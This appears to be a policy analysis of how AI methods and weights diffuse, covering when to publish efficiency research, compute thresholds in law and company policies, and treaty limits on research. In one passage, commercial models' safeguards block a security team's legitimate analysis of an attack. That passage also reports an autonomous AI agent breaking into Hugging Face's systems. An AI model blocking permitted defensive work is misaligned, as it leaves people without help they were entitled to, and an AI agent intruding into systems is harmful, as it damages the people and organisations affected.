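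Release may be the worse choice even when the condition holds, because the model may be more useful for attack than for defence. If λ_S is 2 and λ_D is 0.5, but adversaries find the model five times as useful as defenders do, release adds 0.68 to the adversaries' expected capability after a year and 0.61 to the defenders'. Release also gives nearly the full capability to opportunistic attackers, whose λ is close to zero because they have little money or skill and might never find a substitute. Nobody can recall the weights if the harm is worse than expected.

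A developer can instead give selected defenders the model first and release it to everyone later. This helps only if the defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose that, on average, defenders take two years to put protection in place and adversaries take three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then has an 11% chance of succeeding, and making it longer barely helps.

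With Commey's baseline numbers, the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years followed by public release, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. The baseline numbers are assumptions, and the ranking depends heavily on them. Permanent controlled access was best in 7.7% of the combinations Commey tried when the inputs varied over narrow ranges, and in 32.3% when they varied over wide ones. Nobody has measured λ_S or λ_D, so the model is more useful for identifying what a developer should estimate than for choosing a policy.

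One incident shows how restrictions can hinder defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The company's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained the attacker's commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Commey notes that the incident doesn't show that releasing more weights would have prevented the attack.

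### What carries over from weights to methods

Commey studies the release of weights and holds the release of training code and data fixed, though the main point also applies to methods. Keeping a method secret does little to delay a state that can steal it or a rival whose researchers will soon discover it themselves, but it may delay a university for years.

The effects on attackers and defenders are much less direct. Neither an opportunistic criminal nor a hospital's security team can train a large model, so a published method helps them only when some developer uses it to train a model and gives them access. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore ask which other developers the paper would help and what they would do with their models. If one of them releases the weights of everything it trains, helping that developer eventually helps everyone who can run its models.

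The argument that publishing helps defenders is weaker for methods than for models. Hugging Face's team needed a working model that week, and a paper on optimizers would not have helped. A developer can also train a model to refuse harmful requests by default, which at least deters casual misuse, but can't build a similar safeguard into a published method.

### What keeping a method secret costs

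Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, consulted 20 experts about protecting training methods. Their July 2026 report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that methods are harder to protect than model weights. A company can keep weights on a few secure servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. Some of the most valuable methods are also easy to pass on. The central idea of the Transformer, for example, could leak in a casual conversation.

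A method is easier to keep secret if it is long and complicated, if few employees need it, and if outsiders can't infer it from the product. How long the method will stay valuable also matters, because protecting it for three years makes little sense if others will find it in three months.

The report describes five cumulative levels of security:

| Level | Whom it should stop | Effect on research |
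|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Amateurs and opportunistic professionals | Little, since most measures are ordinary good practice |
| 3 | Organised criminals and disloyal employees | Noticeable limits on sharing information and using devices |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Isolated systems, close monitoring of staff, and limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Work only at approved secure sites, with strict separation between teams |

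The top two levels would disrupt research as well as add to the security budget. AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, and level 5 would stop anyone from working across the most sensitive ones. Some measures may take years to prepare and need government help. The experts largely agreed that strong protection was necessary against capable states and very costly, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to each organisation and take no position on which methods to publish.

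Even good security doesn't stop people from changing jobs. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The figure comes from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff.

When a company with level 2 security withholds a method, it mostly delays actors that can neither steal the method nor hire the people who know it. If the company's main concern is a capable state, withholding may achieve very little until the company improves its security.

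### Six questions to answer in order

1. How large is the gain? Use the gain over a well-tuned recent method, with its range of error. If other progress cuts requirements threefold a year, a 1.1-fold gain is worth about one month of it, which rarely justifies a long review. But ten such gains could multiply to as much as 2.6-fold, so a developer should assess related results together.

2. At what scale does it work? The relevant gain is the one that other actors would get at their own level of compute.

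3. Who is just short of a dangerous capability? List the developers that the gain would bring within reach of one, and find out whether they test their models and whether they release weights. If no dangerous capability is close for anyone on the list, the developer can normally publish and skip the remaining questions.

4. How soon would someone else find it? Useful evidence includes recent papers on similar ideas, the amount of compute the discovery took, and the number of groups working on the problem. The answer should be a range.

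5. What would defenders gain? Name the defenders and say what they could do with the full method that they couldn't do if they knew only the size of the gain. If the answer is nothing, telling them privately about the gain is enough.

6. Can the developer keep it secret? Consider how many people know the method, how easily they could explain it, and whether the product reveals it. If the method will leak within weeks, withholding has most of the costs of secrecy and few of the benefits.

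The developer should also check whether the law or a contract limits what it may publish.

### A worked example

Suppose a company discovers a method that makes training three times as efficient in runs above 10^25 FLOP but only 1.2 times as efficient at 10^23 FLOP. With today's methods, a dangerous cyberattack capability requires 10^26 FLOP. The company trains with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new method brings this capability within the company's own reach.

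Two other developers are close to having enough compute for the capability. A careful rival, which tests its models and keeps their weights private, has 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of what it needs. An open-weight developer, which releases everything it trains, has 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of what it needs. A university with 10^23 FLOP has only a thousandth of what it needs, and would get the capability much sooner by downloading the open-weight developer's model than by training its own. Other progress cuts the compute required by a factor of three each year, and the company expects someone else to publish the method in one year.

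The company can publish now or later, leave out details, share the result with selected parties, or withhold it. Assume that if the paper leaves out details, other researchers fill them in after four months. The two developers then reach the capability after these times:

| Option | Careful rival | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | At once | 5.6 months |
| Publish now but omit details | 4 months | 5.6 months |
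| Publish after six months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Share with selected parties, without a leak | 7.6 months | 12 months |
| Withhold | 7.6 months | 12 months |

A six-month embargo delays the open-weight developer by less than two weeks, because even with the method, that developer has to wait 5.6 months for other progress to close the rest of its gap. Omitting details doesn't delay the developer at all. Announcing a threefold gain also shows rivals that one is possible, which may be what they most need to know, as it was for some of the companies that imitated GPT-3.

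Withholding the result delays the open-weight developer by 6.4 months. The company could use that time to find software flaws and get fixes installed. The company also gains a 7.6-month lead over the careful rival, which is enough for Bostrom's six months of work on control.

Defenders wouldn't learn much from the method. But a government testing institute would benefit from knowing that the capability now takes about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, and the company can share that figure in confidence without revealing the method. Sharing the full method would risk a leak. A one-in-five chance of an immediate leak would reduce the expected delay for the open-weight developer from 6.4 months to 5.1.

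On these numbers, the company should withhold the method, tell the institute how large the gain is, and set a date to reconsider. It should publish sooner if another group publishes the method, or once the necessary fixes are in place. After 17.6 months, the open-weight developer will have reached the capability through other progress alone, so secrecy can no longer delay it.

The decision depends mostly on the time to rediscovery. If someone else will publish in six months instead of a year, withholding delays the open-weight developer by less than two weeks, and the case for secrecy depends on the lead over the careful rival. If rediscovery takes two years, the delay is a full year. A common rule therefore matters, because if all the leading developers withheld results like this one, rediscovery might well take two years instead of one.

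The decision also depends on the size of the gain. If the gain were only 1.2-fold, publishing wouldn't give the open-weight developer the capability any sooner and would save the careful rival just two months, so the company could reasonably publish.

### Safety research that also improves efficiency

Some safety research also makes models more capable or cheaper to train. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It helps developers get models to behave as intended, and it also made InstructGPT much better at following instructions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone who obtained the technique before its publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained.

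Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. A developer should therefore try to separate safety work from efficiency results. Suppose researchers build a tool for examining what a network has learned, and use it to find that removing certain data halves the cost of training. They can publish the tool and its safety findings, and use the six questions to decide whether to publish the data result.

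Often the safety and efficiency parts of a result can't be separated, because the efficiency gain is what improves safety. Lower compute use is then partly a reason to publish. In a close race, developers are reluctant to use safety measures that slow their systems down, so they are more likely to adopt one that saves compute. The developer deciding whether to publish has to weigh that benefit against the earlier access to capabilities the paper would give others. It should count the safety benefit only for developers who would use the technique and don't already have something as good.

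If only a handful of companies train models that need the technique, sharing it privately with their safety teams is an attractive compromise, because it provides most of the benefit without helping everyone else. But those companies are also the closest competitors, so this works badly if the main worry is a race between them. Whether a paper needs review should depend on what its technique does. Papers by safety researchers should be reviewed too, unless the efficiency gain is trivial.

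### What developers publish in practice

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the standard example of a delay for safety reasons. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but held back the weights of its larger versions, because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the largest version 264 days after the announcement, according to Commey. OpenAI had described the method publicly from the start, and two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe disagree because, although some actors can repeat the work from a paper, many others with less skill and compute can't, and a delay still affects them.

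According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the head of a Norwegian AI company, doubted that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules.

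The embargo may also have made recruitment harder, since many researchers want to publish. Nolan reports that in 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but in 2026 it hired only about two. Staff also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and a shift towards products, so it is unclear how much the publication rules contributed.

Many AI start-ups publish almost nothing in scientific journals or as preprints. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"; 许, 2026) describes a study led by John Ioannidis, who researches scientific practice at Stanford University. Of 317 private AI companies each worth over $1 billion, more than half had no papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. Together, the companies accounted for about 0.1% of all AI papers published in 2025. At OpenAI, which has about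 4,500 employees, only eight people had five or more such papers. OpenAI has still expanded its research and engineering staff by about 97% a year, according to Zeki, so a company can evidently hire well without publishing many papers.

The study overstates how secretive these companies are because it leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many of them use to announce models and release code. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results and build on them.

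By that standard, some Chinese companies disclose a lot. Moonshot opened paid access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later. K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 are open-weight too. Weights reveal part of the method, such as the network's design, but not how the developer prepared its data or which experiments failed. These releases are therefore much weaker evidence of openness about training methods than DeepSeek's detailed reports on V3 and R1.

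### Safety or commercial advantage?

Commercial motives explain most of this secrecy better than safety does. The scientists who described DeepMind's new rules said the aim was to protect its competitive edge. The rules reportedly also made it harder to publish studies that exposed weaknesses in its products, which are often the studies outside safety researchers most need. Start-ups also have a clear incentive to keep results secret. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, says that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies gain little from disclosure. Google, for example, patented parts of the Transformer, but nobody paid to use it.

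Commey notes that releasing weights can also benefit a company commercially, by attracting users, setting a technical standard or undercutting a competitor's product, while any misuse harms other people. A company that sells access to its models earns money from restricting them whether or not that makes anyone safer. So a company's preference for either approach is poor evidence of what would be best for everyone else.

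Keeping a method secret delays dangerous actors just as long whether the motive is profit or safety, but the two motives lead companies to withhold different results. A company that cares only about profit will hide a harmless method that saves it money, and may publish a hazardous one that has no commercial value. It also has little reason to warn defenders, or to publish once the danger has passed. When a company says it is withholding a method for safety, outsiders can ask which actors this delays and by how long, whom the company has told about the gain, and what would lead it to publish.

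## How to set compute thresholds that hold as efficiency improves

Keeping a method secret depends on the developer's choice and often delays other actors by only months. Governments have mostly tried to control dangerous models through compute thresholds instead. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law, treaty or company policy imposes duties or limits. Thresholds are easy to state and fairly easy to check, but better methods weaken them by letting developers reach the same capability with less compute and stay below the threshold.

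### How a fixed threshold loses force

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP because a worrying capability takes that much compute to train today. The threshold stays the same while the requirement falls:

| Years later | Compute needed at 3-fold a year (FLOP) | Compute needed at 10-fold a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
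| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 |

A small company could afford the compute for the last figure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. If efficiency improves 2- to 50-fold a year, the wider range suggested earlier, the requirement after three years could be anywhere from 1.3 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^19 FLOP.

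A legislature can allow for efficiency gains by setting the threshold below the compute requirement. Substituting the threshold for an actor's compute in the time-to-access formula gives how long the margin lasts. A tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, one year at 10-fold and about seven months at 50-fold.

Meanwhile, as developers use more compute, the threshold covers more and more models that nobody meant it to cover. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the rule's purpose. A rule meant only for the few leading developers needs a rising threshold, while one meant to cover a fixed danger needs a falling one, so no single number can serve both purposes for long.

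### Thresholds now in law

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. | The European Commission can amend the number |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | The developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. | The state legislature must amend the law |
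| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | The developer had to report the training run to the government. | Revoked in January 2025 |

The European threshold is the easiest to update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the Commission can change it by a delegated act, which doesn't need full approval by Parliament. The AI Act lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to do so. It also lets the Commission apply the same duties to sufficiently capable models below the threshold, a power that matters more as efficiency improves.

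SB 53 is slower to change. From 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year but can only make recommendations to the legislature. Anthropic (2026) notes in a post on its own policy that New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. Congress has not replaced the executive order.

The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. AlphaFold's training used only about a thousandth of that compute, so a single threshold for all models is a poor fit for biology.

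### Is compute a good filter?

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker as calling such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of Hooker's reasons is that developers can make a model more capable after training, for example by letting it write many answers and choose the best.

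Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, then using tests of the model itself to determine which safeguards it needs. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it against the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a high threshold places no burden on the rest of the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

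Events since 2024 support Hooker's view more than the opposing one. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both models were close to the frontier when they were released, yet both are below the EU's threshold. FLOP counts also barely reflect the benchmark gains of early reasoning models such as o1.

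Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that none of the main threshold rules covers inference, the computation a model performs when people use it. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP of training takes only 10^24 if the model uses much more computation on each answer. Ansari also cites other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning someone else's model, reusing parts of it or expanding it. A regulator could monitor inference instead, but Ansari rates none of 20 possible mechanisms as adequate against a state that runs the models itself.

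Mertens and colleagues found that compute is still a good indicator of which models are most capable, at least among those without reasoning training. The evidence therefore supports using Heim and Koessler's filter to find the most capable models, but not assuming that every model below the threshold is safe. That assumption becomes less reliable the longer the threshold stays fixed.

### Ways to keep a threshold up to date

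A legislature could lower the threshold on a schedule, such as dividing it by three each year. Developers would know their duties years ahead, but the legislature would have to choose a rate, which is the most uncertain part of the forecast. If the compute needed for a given capability actually fell 10-fold a year, a 3-fold schedule would leave the threshold 37 times too high after three years. Progress can also come in jumps that can't be scheduled for. Each cut brings more developers under the rules, which weakens the argument that only a few companies bear the burden.

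A threshold stated in effective compute would, in principle, adjust automatically as efficiency improves. But the law would have to fix a reference method, and that choice can determine whether a training run crosses the threshold. The mixture-of-experts run described earlier would be far below a threshold of 10^25 effective FLOP if the reference were ordinary Transformers, but above it if the reference were LSTMs. The regulator would also depend on developers to measure their own efficiency. A developer that keeps its methods secret could report a low figure, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

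Testing capabilities directly avoids having to infer danger from compute, but the developer has to train the model first. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits on capability, partly to avoid that inference, but fall back on compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Test results can also be ambiguous. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

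A regulator can also base coverage on the developer's size, as SB 53 does in part with its revenue test. Such a rule keeps covering a large company as its methods improve, including the models it trains with little compute. But it doesn't cover a small group with an efficient method and no revenue, which is the kind of group that falling compute requirements help.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what is measurable. A sensible compromise is for regulators to cover large developers by size, use compute to identify others, and use test results to decide when to require expensive safeguards. An outdated compute threshold then does less damage because the rule doesn't depend on it alone.

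### Company triggers in effective compute

Effective compute has worked better inside companies, which know their own methods and can use their previous model as the reference. Anthropic and OpenAI both used multiples of effective compute to decide when to test a model again.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that, from October 2024, the company required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. The interval had previously been three months. Anthropic (2026) says on the policy's web page that one round of tests had finished three days late, and that it extended the interval to avoid rushed testing.

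In the earlier example, where a company's effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the company would have to run new tests every 5.2 months under a fourfold trigger in effective compute, but only once a year under a fourfold trigger in ordinary FLOP. The six-month limit also covers improvements that a company might struggle to express in effective compute. A criticism discussed on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, was that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether either condition applied, instead of promising an assessment at least every six months.

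In the same 2024 revision, Anthropic dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the tested model and a dangerous capability. Its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and it concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer it needed. Effective compute is limited as a safety measure because a company can calculate that its next model will have six times as much of it without knowing what the model will be able to do.

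Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, requires a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic attributed the rewrite to ambiguous capability thresholds, slow government action and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. It didn't mention effective compute, so its reason for dropping the trigger is unknown. The policy still uses effective compute in its definition of a dramatic acceleration in AI research, which would require growth in effective compute to rise from a baseline of ninefold to 81-fold.

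OpenAI set a tighter trigger in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2023), promising to repeat its tests as often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, it doubles about every 2.6 months. The second version (OpenAI, 2025) instead emphasises tests at each covered deployment. Reasoning methods had made it possible to release better models more often and with less training, so OpenAI wanted quick, repeatable tests with occasional deeper checks.

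OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal duties, does use legal compute thresholds, and describes the Preparedness Framework as independent of them. OpenAI was still applying the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that tests of the then-unreleased model Astra showed such large advances that the company could not rule out "critical" capabilities, the framework's highest level. OpenAI reached that conclusion from the tests and expert judgement, without using a compute figure.

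### Choosing a number

A regulator that does use a threshold in physical FLOP can calculate it from the danger it wants to catch:

T = R / (m × a^t)

Here T is the threshold, R is the compute the capability takes today, and a is the factor by which requirements fall each year. t is the time until the regulator can next change the threshold, including the time it takes to pass the change. The margin m allows for errors in R and for gains from post-training or longer thinking.

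Suppose R is 10^26 FLOP, m is 10 and a is 10. If the next revision is two years away, the threshold should be 10^23 FLOP. If the regulator can revise it within six months, the threshold can be 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 32 times higher, with the same protection. Fast revision therefore benefits developers as well as the public, because it exempts many smaller training runs from the rule. If efficiency improves 50-fold a year, the two thresholds become 4 × 10^21 and 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so slow revision lowers the threshold more when progress is fast.

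A threshold this cautious will catch many harmless models, so the duties it triggers should be light, such as telling the regulator about the training run and doing a short set of tests. The regulator should also count post-training compute, ask whether the developer used a stronger model as a teacher, and keep the power to regulate a capable model that falls below the threshold.

### Treaty limits and restrictions on research

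Efficiency gains weaken a ban on large training runs just as they weaken a reporting rule, but the consequences are worse if the ban fails. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement meant to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than humans, which they think could cause human extinction. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors from both countries would check that they use only methods on an approved list.

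Other proposals would allow far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which give numbers. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would both ban it above 10^27. Efficiency gains of 3-fold a year would cover the gap between 10^24 and 10^27 in about six years, and gains of 10-fold a year would cover it in three. Miotti and Aguirre also cap the speed of a computing cluster, which limits how quickly anyone could break the rule. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 116 days under Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP per second, and more than three years under Miotti's cap of 10^19.

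The draft agreement allows unusually fast changes to its thresholds. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change them at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either country could veto the change.

Even so, Scher and colleagues don't think governments could keep lowering the limits indefinitely. Their agreement requires clusters of more than 16 H100 chips to move to monitored sites. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. A single invention could also erase the limit's safety margin without warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute requirements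 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at 3-fold a year. For these reasons, they would also restrict efficiency research.

The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across many scattered sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general capabilities. An international body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

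Each country would have an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. The United States and China would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection and, if necessary, asylum. Rewards could also help. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

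### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The legal precedents they cite show that governments can restrict research, but that doing so is contested. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech.

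Banning AI efficiency research is harder to justify than banning research on bomb design, because efficiency research has so many ordinary uses. Exempting applications doesn't protect work on the general methods behind them. The ban would also stop outsiders from publishing the kind of tests that have shown many claimed gains to be exaggerated. Whether these losses are acceptable depends mainly on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Someone who expects extinction has a much stronger reason to accept them than someone who only wants to slow the spread of cyberattack tools.

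Research at leading AI companies is easier to monitor than work by small groups elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that these companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Two determined governments could plausibly keep track of a group that size. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. A few researchers working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers could easily go unnoticed. *The Closing Window* adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state unwilling to open its military data centres to inspectors may also refuse access to its classified research.

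AI systems that do research pose a deeper problem, since nobody can interview or track them like human employees. *The Closing Window* predicts that restrictions on people will be far less effective once AI can automate the work. Governments would then have to monitor how people use existing models. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one and is much harder to detect. The draft agreement assumes that this monitoring isn't yet necessary. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superhuman AI development. That assumption is weaker at the end of 2026, when METR thinks AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic and anyone can download models that build complete cyberattacks by themselves.

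The argument for acting early is that methods are hard to take back. *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. It rates continued algorithmic progress "Almost Impossible" to reverse, but the spread of chips to hidden sites only "Difficult". These ratings are judgements, though the comparison makes sense because a government can seize chips but cannot make researchers everywhere forget a method. The paper concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. It does not recommend such restrictions now, and instead proposes tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, monitoring capabilities and building diplomatic trust.

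### Would limits on hardware slow research?

Limiting hardware without also policing ideas may not slow efficiency gains much, because researchers seem able to find many better methods with little compute. Even a cap at GPT-2's training compute or at eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations that Barnett catalogued.

Many important methods took little compute to develop. The draft agreement allows 10^22 FLOP in a single unmonitored run, enough to repeat the experiments in the Transformer paper 250 times. The FlashAttention experiments used 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model.

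Caps on hardware would restrict a different group of research projects. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, took negligible FLOP to develop but used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, three times the draft agreement's limit for unmonitored clusters. The Chinchilla experiments would have needed approval. Tight limits would therefore mostly restrict research on planning and running large training runs, and would barely affect work on new network designs.

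The caps might exclude more of this work in future. The hardware capacity used to develop innovations has grown about 2.1-fold a year, and the compute slightly faster. If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that needs significant compute will take 10^24 FLOP to develop, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels would then exclude about half of such work, and would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

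The study could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out failed experiments and later work to confirm that a method scales, which makes caps look less effective than they would be. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. They might also concentrate on methods that suit small training runs, which is the worst outcome for a threshold. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. The evidence supports these conclusions for the methods of the past decade, but is much less clear for those of the next decade.

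### Export controls and published methods

Export controls already restrict the transfer of some technical knowledge, but the US Export Administration Regulations generally don't apply to unclassified technology that has been made public without restrictions on its further spread. If a technology does need a licence, sharing it with a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export under the "deemed exports" rule, as Scher and colleagues describe it. A company might therefore need a licence to explain a controlled, unpublished method to one foreign engineer, yet be free to publish the same method.

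American law has been stricter in the past. Scher and colleagues note that arms export rules restricted cryptography until 1996. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government forbid patent applicants from publishing or even using their inventions, and the government has done so for hundreds of inventions in cryptography. That power would reach few AI methods, because most companies that want to protect a method keep it secret rather than apply for a patent.

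China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and gives open-source exports a simpler licensing process. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Because the exemption covers only technology that is already public, the government may have some control over a first release, depending on how the final rules define an export.

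In both countries, then, export controls largely don't cover published methods. They can slow private transfers of methods between companies, but a regulator setting a compute threshold should assume that any published method is available to every developer with the skill to use it.
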